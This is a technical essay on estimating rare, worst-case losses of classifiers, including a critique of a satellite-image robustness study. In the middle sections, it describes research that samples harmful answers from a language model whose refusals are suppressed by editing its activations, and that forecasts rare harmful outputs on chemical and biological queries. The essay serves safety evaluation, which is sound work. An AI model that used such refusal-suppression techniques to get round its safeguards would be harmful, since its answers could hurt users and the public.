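A single curve for all images hides differences between kinds of image, so extreme quantile regression lets the curve's parameters depend on the attributes Z. *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) lists versions based on additive models, gradient boosting, neural networks and random forests. *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (2025) uses the forest only to measure how similar examples are. It then estimates the tail at given attributes by fitting an extreme value distribution by maximum likelihood, with more weight on similar examples. The method models the largest value in each block of data instead of the excesses over a threshold.

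To see what such a method can add, suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 images are cloudy. Losses exceed 5 on 11% of the cloudy images and on 1% of the clear ones, which together make up 2% of all images. If σ = 1.2 and ξ = 0.1 for both kinds, the tail averages for the worst 0.1% are:

- 14.3 for cloudy images
- 9.8 for clear images
- 11.0 for all images together

The two kinds share a shape parameter, ξ, so all 200 excesses help to estimate it. If each kind had its own ξ, one would be estimated from 110 excesses and the other from 90. With many attributes, making the model more flexible leaves fewer extreme losses for estimating each parameter.

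Expected shortfall regression estimates the tail average at each value of Z directly. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026) mentions uses in finance and in studies of treatments whose effects differ mainly in the tail. *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025) brings in neural networks and heavy-tailed data. One simple version first estimates the (1 − α) quantile q(Z), then uses least squares to predict

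q(Z) + (ℓ − q(Z))₊ / α

from Z. This is the cutoff formula applied separately at each Z. In group A of the 1,000-image example, with α = 10%, the quantile is 0.05. The new outcome is 0.05 for the 95% of images with a small loss and 29.55 for the 5% with a loss of 3. Its mean is 1.525, which is indeed the average of the worst 10% of losses in that group.

The new outcome has a standard deviation of 6.4, ten times that of the losses, so the regression needs far more data than fitting conditional risk does. Averaging its results over all images gives the mean of the per-input tail averages, not W_α.

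### Robust estimators and the failures they remove

Extreme value methods rely on the largest losses, while robust estimators limit their influence because a single loss can dominate a small tail. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) constructs a heavy-tailed case in which one model has a lower true tail average than another, but changing a single observation can reverse which model looks better in the sample. The chance of drawing a sample this sensitive shrinks only slowly as the data grow.

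They propose a truncated median-of-means estimator, which works as follows:

1. Split the sample into blocks.
2. For a trial cutoff η, compute the cutoff formula in each block, with very large terms cut down to a fixed limit.
3. Take the median of the block results, and choose the η that makes it lowest.

A few corrupted examples can spoil only a few blocks, so they barely move the median. Mulumudi and colleagues prove an error bound that holds even if an adversary has corrupted a share ε of the data. If the mean squared loss is at most M, the part of the bound due to corruption is proportional to √(Mε)/α. With heavier tails, the error shrinks more slowly as ε falls.

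Median-of-means estimation treats rare failures the same way as corrupted examples. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 images have a loss of 14 and the rest have a loss of 0.05. The tail average at α = 1% is 14. With 50 blocks of 20 images, at least 40 blocks contain no large loss, so the median-of-means estimate is 0.05. This estimate is right if the ten images are mislabeled, but if they are real failures, it leaves out the losses the evaluator wanted to measure.

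The bound is consistent with this. Fifty blocks can tolerate up to 24 corrupted images, or 2.4%, and M is about 2 here. Even before it is multiplied by the unspecified constant, the corruption term is therefore about 22, which exceeds the 14 being estimated. Because the tolerated share of bad data is larger than α, the whole tail could be bad data.

Truncation without the median is milder. For a simpler estimator of this kind, Mulumudi and colleagues set the limit at √(Mn) when the variance is finite. The limit in this example is about 44, so truncation would not change any of the losses. Robust methods suit data whose labels nobody can check, or comparisons in which one stray example should not decide the winner. Checking labels by hand is safer for finding rare failures. Reporting the robust and ordinary estimates together shows how much the result depends on a few examples.

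### Searching for failures

Random testing takes many trials to find rare failures, so researchers developed methods that concentrate on the cases most likely to fail. An influential early example is *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018), which tested software agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. After 300,000 training attempts, the typical agent in the standing task fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Even a random test of another 300,000 attempts would have had a 6.5% chance of finding no failure.

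An agent that rarely fails provides few examples of failure to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a failure predictor on earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. They then drew many random starting conditions and tested the agent only on those with the highest predicted risk. For the typical agent, finding a failure this way took 198 times fewer attempts in the driving task and 3,100 times fewer in the standing task.

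A search like this shows that failures exist but not how common they are. To estimate their frequency, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which tests risky cases more often and gives them a smaller weight to compensate, as in *Active Testing*. They sampled each case x in proportion to its natural frequency times √f(x), where f(x) is its predicted chance of failure. This gives the least variable estimate when the predictions are right. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, they needed 750 attempts instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for standing.

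Suppose that a risk model flags 1% of images, and that the classifier fails on 5% of those and 0.01% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.06%, so labelling 1,000 random images would reveal a failure less than half the time. Labelling 500 flagged and 500 other images would reveal about 25 failures.

However, about 95% of the time the 500 unflagged images would contain no failure, and the estimate would be about 0.05%, a sixth below the true rate. In the remaining cases, a single failure among the unflagged images would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. The method is unbiased but usually gives too low an estimate. Uesato and colleagues warn of this when the predictor underestimates the risk of some failures, and suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

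*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to language models. These models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request a thousand times may still comply once. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, 1.6% of 313 harmful requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

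Angell and colleagues sample answers from an unsafe version of the same model rather than from a weaker earlier model. They make this version by changing the model's internal activations to suppress refusals. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If harmful answers have probability 0.01% in the original and 10% in the unsafe version, 500 samples from the unsafe version would contain about 50 harmful answers, while 500 from the original would most likely contain none. They report that their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They needed access to the model's weights, and they used another model to judge which answers were harmful.

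### Forecasting failures on unseen queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory to forecast the risk of untested queries from the estimated risks of tested ones. For each test query, they measure the probability p of a harmful output and compute the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, and extend the line to smaller shares.

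A straight line means that −ln p for the riskiest query falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the power is −1/4 and the riskiest of 1,000 queries has p = 0.0001, so −ln p is 9.2. For the riskiest of 100,000 queries, −ln p would be 9.2 / 100^(1/4), or about 2.9. That query would produce the harmful output about 5% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts, then compared these with the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 new queries. To save computation, most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, or a keyword in it, rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

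The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a lognormal curve to all the queries, which supports fitting only the tail. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the first figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were typically off by a factor of more than 3,000. Some large misses are to be expected, because each line was fitted to only ten points.

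Angell and colleagues ran a different test on unseen queries. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, which gave 7,725 queries, and estimated the risk of each. Rewording mattered a great deal: for one request to Phi-4, it raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. They put a random 30% of the queries in an evaluation set and treated the other 70% as future use. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a risk of at most τ, the forecast chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

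1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if one evaluation query in 1,000 exceeds τ, the forecast is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will exceed it. Angell and colleagues describe the forecasts as reliable and show the agreement in a graph, but they give no error figure to compare with those of Jones and colleagues.

This test is easier than it may seem. If the split was over individual rewordings, as the description suggests, almost every request had versions in both sets, so the "unseen" queries were new wordings of familiar requests. The formula also uses only the observed shares and no fitted tail, so it cannot forecast a risk higher than any in the evaluation set. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation queries exceeds τ, the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. But the true share could still be as high as 0.13% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate at least one of the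 5,400 future queries would almost certainly exceed τ.

Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed harmful texts in Jones and colleagues' extrapolation with their own risk estimates, which measure harm directly. A convincing test would hold out whole requests, not just some rewordings of each, and make the future set many times larger than the evaluation set.

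## Checking for underestimation: the satellite-image classifiers

Li and colleagues tested whether the worst-subgroup loss W_α, estimated on old satellite images, could help an analyst choose the classifier that would perform best on future ones. The classifier with the lowest estimate did perform best. But an appendix shows underestimation, with the largest fitted risks well below the largest losses. The winning classifier also had an adjusted temperature, which affects the tail of its losses.

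### Four classifiers with similar averages

The task comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks in which the test data differ from the training data. A classifier looks at a satellite image and picks one of 62 uses for the land or building in it, such as a barn or an airport terminal. The classifiers learned from 76,863 images taken between 2002 and 2013. Li and colleagues estimated W_α on 11,483 other images from the same years and used 22,108 images from 2016–2018 as the future. (Their appendix gives 19,915 for the older set, but *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) lists that as the size of a separate set from 2013–2016.)

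Three of the classifiers were convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Two were 121-layer DenseNets, one trained with ERM and the other with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which adds a penalty if different regions or years would need different final layers. The third, DPN-68, has a different design.

The fourth classifier builds on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP can classify an image without further training by finding the class name that fits it best, but its accuracy on the older satellite images was only 19.3%. Training it on satellite images raised the accuracy to 70.2% but removed much of its robustness to new conditions. To balance the two, Wortsman and colleagues (2021) had proposed WiSE-FT, which takes a weighted average of the original and retrained networks' parameters. Li and colleagues gave the original network a 60%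 share because that mix was about as accurate as the other classifiers.

| Classifier | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Loss, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa, 2016–2018 | Loss, Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
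| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

All four classifiers lost accuracy on the later images, and they did worst in Africa. Li and colleagues point out that the later African images included many of single-unit and multi-unit housing.

Mean loss on the older images favoured DenseNet IRM, but the estimated W_α favoured CLIP WiSE-FT, by a margin that grew as α shrank. The estimated W_α also favoured CLIP when Li and colleagues added the true class to Z, and when they replaced the class with CLIP's numerical encoding of the class name.

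They then repeated the comparison with two weaker ImageNet networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11. For each, they mixed a version of CLIP WiSE-FT that matched its accuracy, giving the retrained network 24% or 27% of the weight.

| Classifier | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Loss, 2002–2013 | Estimated W at α = 10% | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-24 | 47% | 2.84 | 3.47 | 45% | 2.85 |
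| ResNet-18 | 48% | 2.84 | 5.05 | 40% | 3.36 |
| CLIP WiSE-27 | 51% | 3.07 | 3.54 | 48% | 3.08 |
| VGG-11 | 51% | 3.06 | 6.07 | 45% | 3.68 |

In both pairs, the averages were almost identical on the older images, but the tail estimates were far apart, and the CLIP model was more accurate on the later images. The size of the tail gap did not predict the size of the accuracy gap, however. The VGG-11 pair differed by 2.53 in W and 3 percentage points in accuracy, while the ResNet-18 pair differed by 1.58 in W and 5 percentage points in accuracy.

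These results are weaker evidence than beating five networks might suggest. All three CLIP models are mixes of the same two networks, and Wortsman and colleagues had already found that such mixes perform well when data change. The study therefore makes only one comparison, between CLIP and ImageNet networks, and its result was largely known beforehand. The error bars on the main curves show only how much the estimates varied over 50 random runs. Every run used the same 11,483 images, so the bars leave out most of the uncertainty about which images happened to be in the set.

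### What the histograms show

Li and colleagues drew histograms of the recorded losses and fitted risks for DenseNet ERM and CLIP WiSE-FT, using a logarithmic vertical axis that makes the rare extreme losses visible. DenseNet ERM has more extreme losses than CLIP WiSE-FT, and they attribute this to DenseNet ERM's overconfidence in its wrong answers. Its largest fitted risks are far smaller than its largest losses.

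Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two histograms are not directly comparable, because conditional risk is a smoothed version of the losses. They still conclude that simple estimators "may consistently underestimate" conditional risk. The histograms alone cannot establish this, because even a perfect estimate of conditional risk would be less extreme than the losses.

A better reason to suspect real underestimation is that the regression had so few images for each kind of example. Five regions, eleven years and 62 classes make 3,410 combinations, with about three validation images for each, and each regression used only half of the images. XGBoost, the boosted-tree program that fitted the risks, must pool many combinations to get a stable mean, which lowers the estimated risk for the worst ones.

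How much this affects the published values of W_α depends on which estimator produced them. The main text of the later version refers to the corrected estimate, which adds held-out residuals and so corrects simple shrinkage. The appendix describes fitting XGBoost on half the images, estimating W_α on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging, but it doesn't mention the correction. The 2021 conference version defines only the plug-in estimate, and its main results match those of the later version. The curves are therefore probably plug-in estimates, which have the full shortfall of the fitted risks.

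### When the ranking could reverse

Li and colleagues argue that the shortfall does not endanger their conclusion. Fitted risks fall further short for the ImageNet networks than for CLIP, so the true difference should be even larger than the estimated one. If a classifier's shortfall is its true W_α minus the estimate, the argument is

true gap = estimated gap + (DenseNet's shortfall − CLIP's shortfall).

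The arithmetic is right, but the histograms do not measure these shortfalls. They compare fitted risks with losses on individual images. An overconfident classifier's losses vary widely even among images of the same kind, so its visible gap would be wider even if both fits were perfect.

The ranking reverses if the classifier that looks safer has a much larger shortfall than its rival, which can happen when one classifier fails badly on a small group and the other fails moderately on a larger one. The classifier from the 1,000-image example has a W of 4.03 at α = 4%. Suppose a second classifier has a mean loss of 2 on a group of 100 images and low losses elsewhere. A tree with at least 100 images per leaf can put that group in its own leaf and correctly estimate 2. For the first classifier, the tree mixes group B with 60 easier images and estimates 1.73. The first classifier then looks safer,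 although its worst subgroup has about twice the loss.

The ranking of ResNet-18 and its CLIP counterpart would reverse only if CLIP's shortfall exceeded ResNet-18's by more than 1.58. That seems unlikely, since CLIP's losses appear to fall in a narrow range. An evaluator who has the recorded losses can check the ranking without relying on the regression being accurate. A classifier's W_α is never above the tail average of its raw losses, and the corrected estimate converges to a value at or below W_α as the data grow. So if CLIP's raw tail average is below ResNet-18's corrected estimate by more than sampling error, CLIP has the lower W_α.

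Even a reliable ranking of the classifiers does not show how large their tail losses are. Knowing that a rival classifier's estimate is further off does not help an analyst who needs W_α to be below some limit, or who wants the smallest tail share with an acceptable loss.

### The adjusted temperature

CLIP WiSE-FT had a lower mean loss on the older images (1.6) than the DenseNets (2.4 to 2.8). To test whether W_α could detect CLIP WiSE-FT's robustness when mean loss did not show it, Li and colleagues changed the model's temperature until its mean loss matched DenseNet ERM's 2.78.

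Mean loss is high when a classifier is much too confident and also when it is much too unsure, so two different temperatures can produce the same value. The reported figures suggest that CLIP ended up on the unsure side. Its accuracy in Africa was 23 percentage points lower than on the older images, yet its mean loss was only 0.30 higher. Let a be the mean loss on its correct predictions and b the mean loss on its mistakes, and assume that both stayed the same:

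0.61a + 0.39b = 2.78

0.38a + 0.62b = 3.08.

The solution is a = 2.27 and b = 3.58. These values also predict a loss of 2.85 on all the later images, close to the reported 2.84. A loss of 2.27 on correct predictions corresponds to a probability of only about 10% for the true class. If CLIP had been very confident, with almost no loss on correct predictions, the loss on each mistake would have been about 7.1 and its loss in Africa would have been about 4.4.

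For DenseNet ERM, however, the same equations would give correct predictions a negative loss, which is impossible, so its mean loss per mistake must have been higher in Africa than on the older images. If its correct predictions had zero loss, its mean loss per mistake was about 7.1 on the older images and 8.1 in Africa.

Softer predictions shorten the tail, so part of the gap in W_α may come from the adjustment. This is an inference from a few rounded averages, but the 1,000-image example shows that the effect can be large. Its mean loss happens to be almost the same at temperatures of 1 and 2.

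| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly | 932 | 932 |
| Mean loss | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Largest loss | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| W at α = 4% | 4.03 | 2.11 |
| W at α = 10% | 1.73 | 1.01 |

Both columns describe the same classifier making the same mistakes. An analyst who mistook them for two models would find equal accuracy and equal mean loss, but would conclude that the second was far more robust.

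A classifier that gave all 62 classes equal probability, regardless of the image, would have a loss of ln 62, or 4.13, on every satellite image. Its W at α = 10% would therefore also be 4.13, which is better than the estimates for ResNet-18 and VGG-11.

The adjustment probably does not explain the whole gap. Before the adjustment, CLIP's mean loss was 1.6 with 39% of images wrong, so its mean loss per mistake was at most 4.1. The adjustment lowered that to about 3.6, a small change compared with the difference from DenseNet ERM, though the most extreme losses would have fallen further. DenseNet ERM's losses may distort the comparison more. Its mean loss was much higher than CLIP's original 1.6 at the same accuracy, and a higher temperature might have removed much of the excess and many of its extreme losses.

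Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, warn that comparing classifiers by log-loss at poorly chosen temperatures can produce an arbitrary ranking. In one of their ImageNet experiments, averaging predictions over altered copies of each image seemed to make a group of networks worse, but it made the group better once each method was set to its best temperature. They recommend comparing log-loss only at each model's best temperature. Matching the mean losses, as in the satellite study, instead moves a model that starts with a lower mean loss away from its best temperature.

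Accuracy does not depend on temperature, and CLIP WiSE-FT is still more accurate than DenseNet ERM on the later images, by 3 percentage points overall and 5 in Africa. CLIP therefore does seem more robust. It is unclear how much of the difference in W_α reflected that robustness and how much reflected confidence. The later losses cannot be used to separate the two, because they depend on the same temperatures.

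### Checking the regression

The quickest check is to compare fitted risks with losses on held-out examples. The evaluator sorts these examples by fitted risk, divides them into bins such as the top 1%, the next 4% and the next 5%, and computes the mean fitted risk and mean loss in each. In the top bins, a mean loss well above the fitted risk suggests shrinkage, while one well below it means that some of the variation in fitted risk is noise. For the fit that keeps 60% of the distance from the mean, the top 4% of the 1,000 images have a mean fitted risk of 2.56 and a mean loss of 4.03. With only 40 images in the bin, that difference is about 2.3 standard errors, so it should be confirmed on more data.

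The bins must follow the fitted risk and not the loss, because even a perfect fit falls short of the highest losses.

This comparison does not detect lost resolution, so it does not flag the mixed leaf. To look for such cases, the evaluator can fit different regressions and compare their corrected estimates, because a poor ranking can only lower these on average. The regressions could include boosted trees with large and small leaves, a random forest, and a network that takes image features as input. Differences larger than sampling error are a bad sign, as are estimates that keep rising as the leaves get smaller. In the example, reducing the minimum leaf size from 100 images to 40 can raise the corrected estimate at α = 4% from 1.73 to 4.03.

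The highest of several corrected estimates is the most informative, but it also tends to be too high by chance. With five independent estimates and a standard error of 0.78, the highest would be about 0.9 too high on average. The bias is smaller when all five use the same data, and the evaluator can remove it by choosing the regression on one part of the data and computing the estimate on another. Agreement among the regressions is weaker evidence, since all of them may omit the attribute that matters.

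The evaluator can test whether the procedure detects a bad subgroup by planting one in a copy of the recorded losses. They choose a group by its attributes, such as cloudy images of one region from two particular years, and replace enough of its losses with large ones to give it a known high mean. They then rerun the whole procedure, including the choice of settings. If the planted group is worse than everything else and makes up an α share of the data, the estimate should be close to the group's mean loss. A much lower estimate is a sign that the procedure underestimates tail losses.

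It also helps to check how many of the examples with the highest fitted risks come from the planted group. If few do, the regression has not found that group. Researchers score methods for finding bad subgroups in a similar way. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, takes the ten examples most typical of each subgroup a method finds and counts how many belong to a known bad subgroup.

Repeating the exercise with smaller groups gives a rough detection limit. In the satellite data, a group of 1% holds about 115 images. Half the data includes about 57 of them and four fifths includes about 92, which is a reason to fit the regression with five folds rather than two. The planted groups should include some that only a combination of attributes can identify, because a group defined by one attribute is easy to find and finding it is little evidence that the regression would find the others.

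An evaluator can use known groups to test an estimate without inventing any losses. If Z includes the group label, W_α cannot be lower than the mean loss of any group that makes up at least an α share of the data, so an estimate clearly below that mean is too low. This test catches the mixed leaf's estimate of 1.73, which is far below group B's mean loss of 4.03 even allowing for sampling error. If a group makes up less than an α share, the evaluator can add randomly chosen examples from outside the group to reach α, then use the mean loss of the mixture.

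In the satellite task, Africa is an obvious group to test. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the source of DPN-68 and the two weaker networks, found that Africa was generally the worst region and had the second-fewest training images. The comparison has to use Africa's losses on the older images, because W_α computed on those images gives no guarantee for images whose conditional risk has changed. This rules out DenseNet ERM's loss of 5.41, which comes from 2016–2018.

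The same test can also show when a method has overestimated the loss of a group it flagged as bad. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) compared several methods for finding weak subgroups in photographs of faces. One subgroup that the DOMINO method reported as weak had a slightly lower error rate than the data as a whole. Before acting on a flagged group, an evaluator should compute its mean loss on examples that were not used to find it.

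### Checking the losses

A regression can fit the losses well even when the losses themselves are misleading, so the remaining checks concern the losses. A temperature sweep recomputes them from the saved raw scores at a range of temperatures and repeats the estimate at each one. *Lev-3B* (2026), a study of small language models that make decisions about computer logs, searches 121 temperatures between 0.25 and 4, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. A dozen would be enough here, because each one needs a new loss regression. If the ranking of two classifiers changes within the plausible range, or if most of the gap between them disappears when each has its own best temperature, the classifiers differ mainly in confidence.

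Ashukha and colleagues choose the best temperature without a separate data set. They split the test set randomly into halves, compute the results for each half at the temperature that works best on the other half, and average over five such splits. The evaluator should also report the result at the deployed system's own temperature.

Reporting W_α for the 0-1 loss alongside the cross-entropy version is an easier check for the same problem. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) notes that a subgroup's risk does not depend on calibration under 0-1 loss but does under most other losses. A large gap between models in cross-entropy with a small gap in error rate therefore suggests that they differ mainly in confidence. The African figures fit this pattern, since DenseNet ERM's mean loss was 76% higher than CLIP's, while its error rate was 67% against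 CLIP's 62%.

Li and colleagues suggest using 0-1 loss but leave it to future work, because it takes only two values and they expect this to make conditional risk harder to estimate. The regression does have to estimate an error rate from individual hits and misses, but each image counts for at most one mistake, so a few extreme losses cannot dominate the fit. The two losses may also pick out different subgroups, and the developer could use the difference to decide whether to work on the classifier's mistakes or its confidence.

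Finally, someone should look at the images with the largest losses. A large share of wrong or disputable labels is a sign of trouble, especially if they come from a few classes or one source. *Good at captioning, bad at counting* (2024) tested vision-language models on the same benchmark and attributes the large differences between classes partly to ambiguous labels. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, often classified images from other classes as multi-unit housing. Some of these were surely real mistakes, but single-unit and multi-unit housing may be hard to tell apart from above.

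If Z includes the true class, a wrong label also puts the image in the wrong group. A few confidently classified images with wrong labels can then make a rare class look like the worst subgroup. One way to measure the effect of ambiguity is to merge the classes that people confuse, add up their predicted probabilities and estimate W_α again. If the estimate falls sharply, much of the tail loss came from confusion between those classes. That confusion matters to a planner counting homes but not to someone mapping built-up land.
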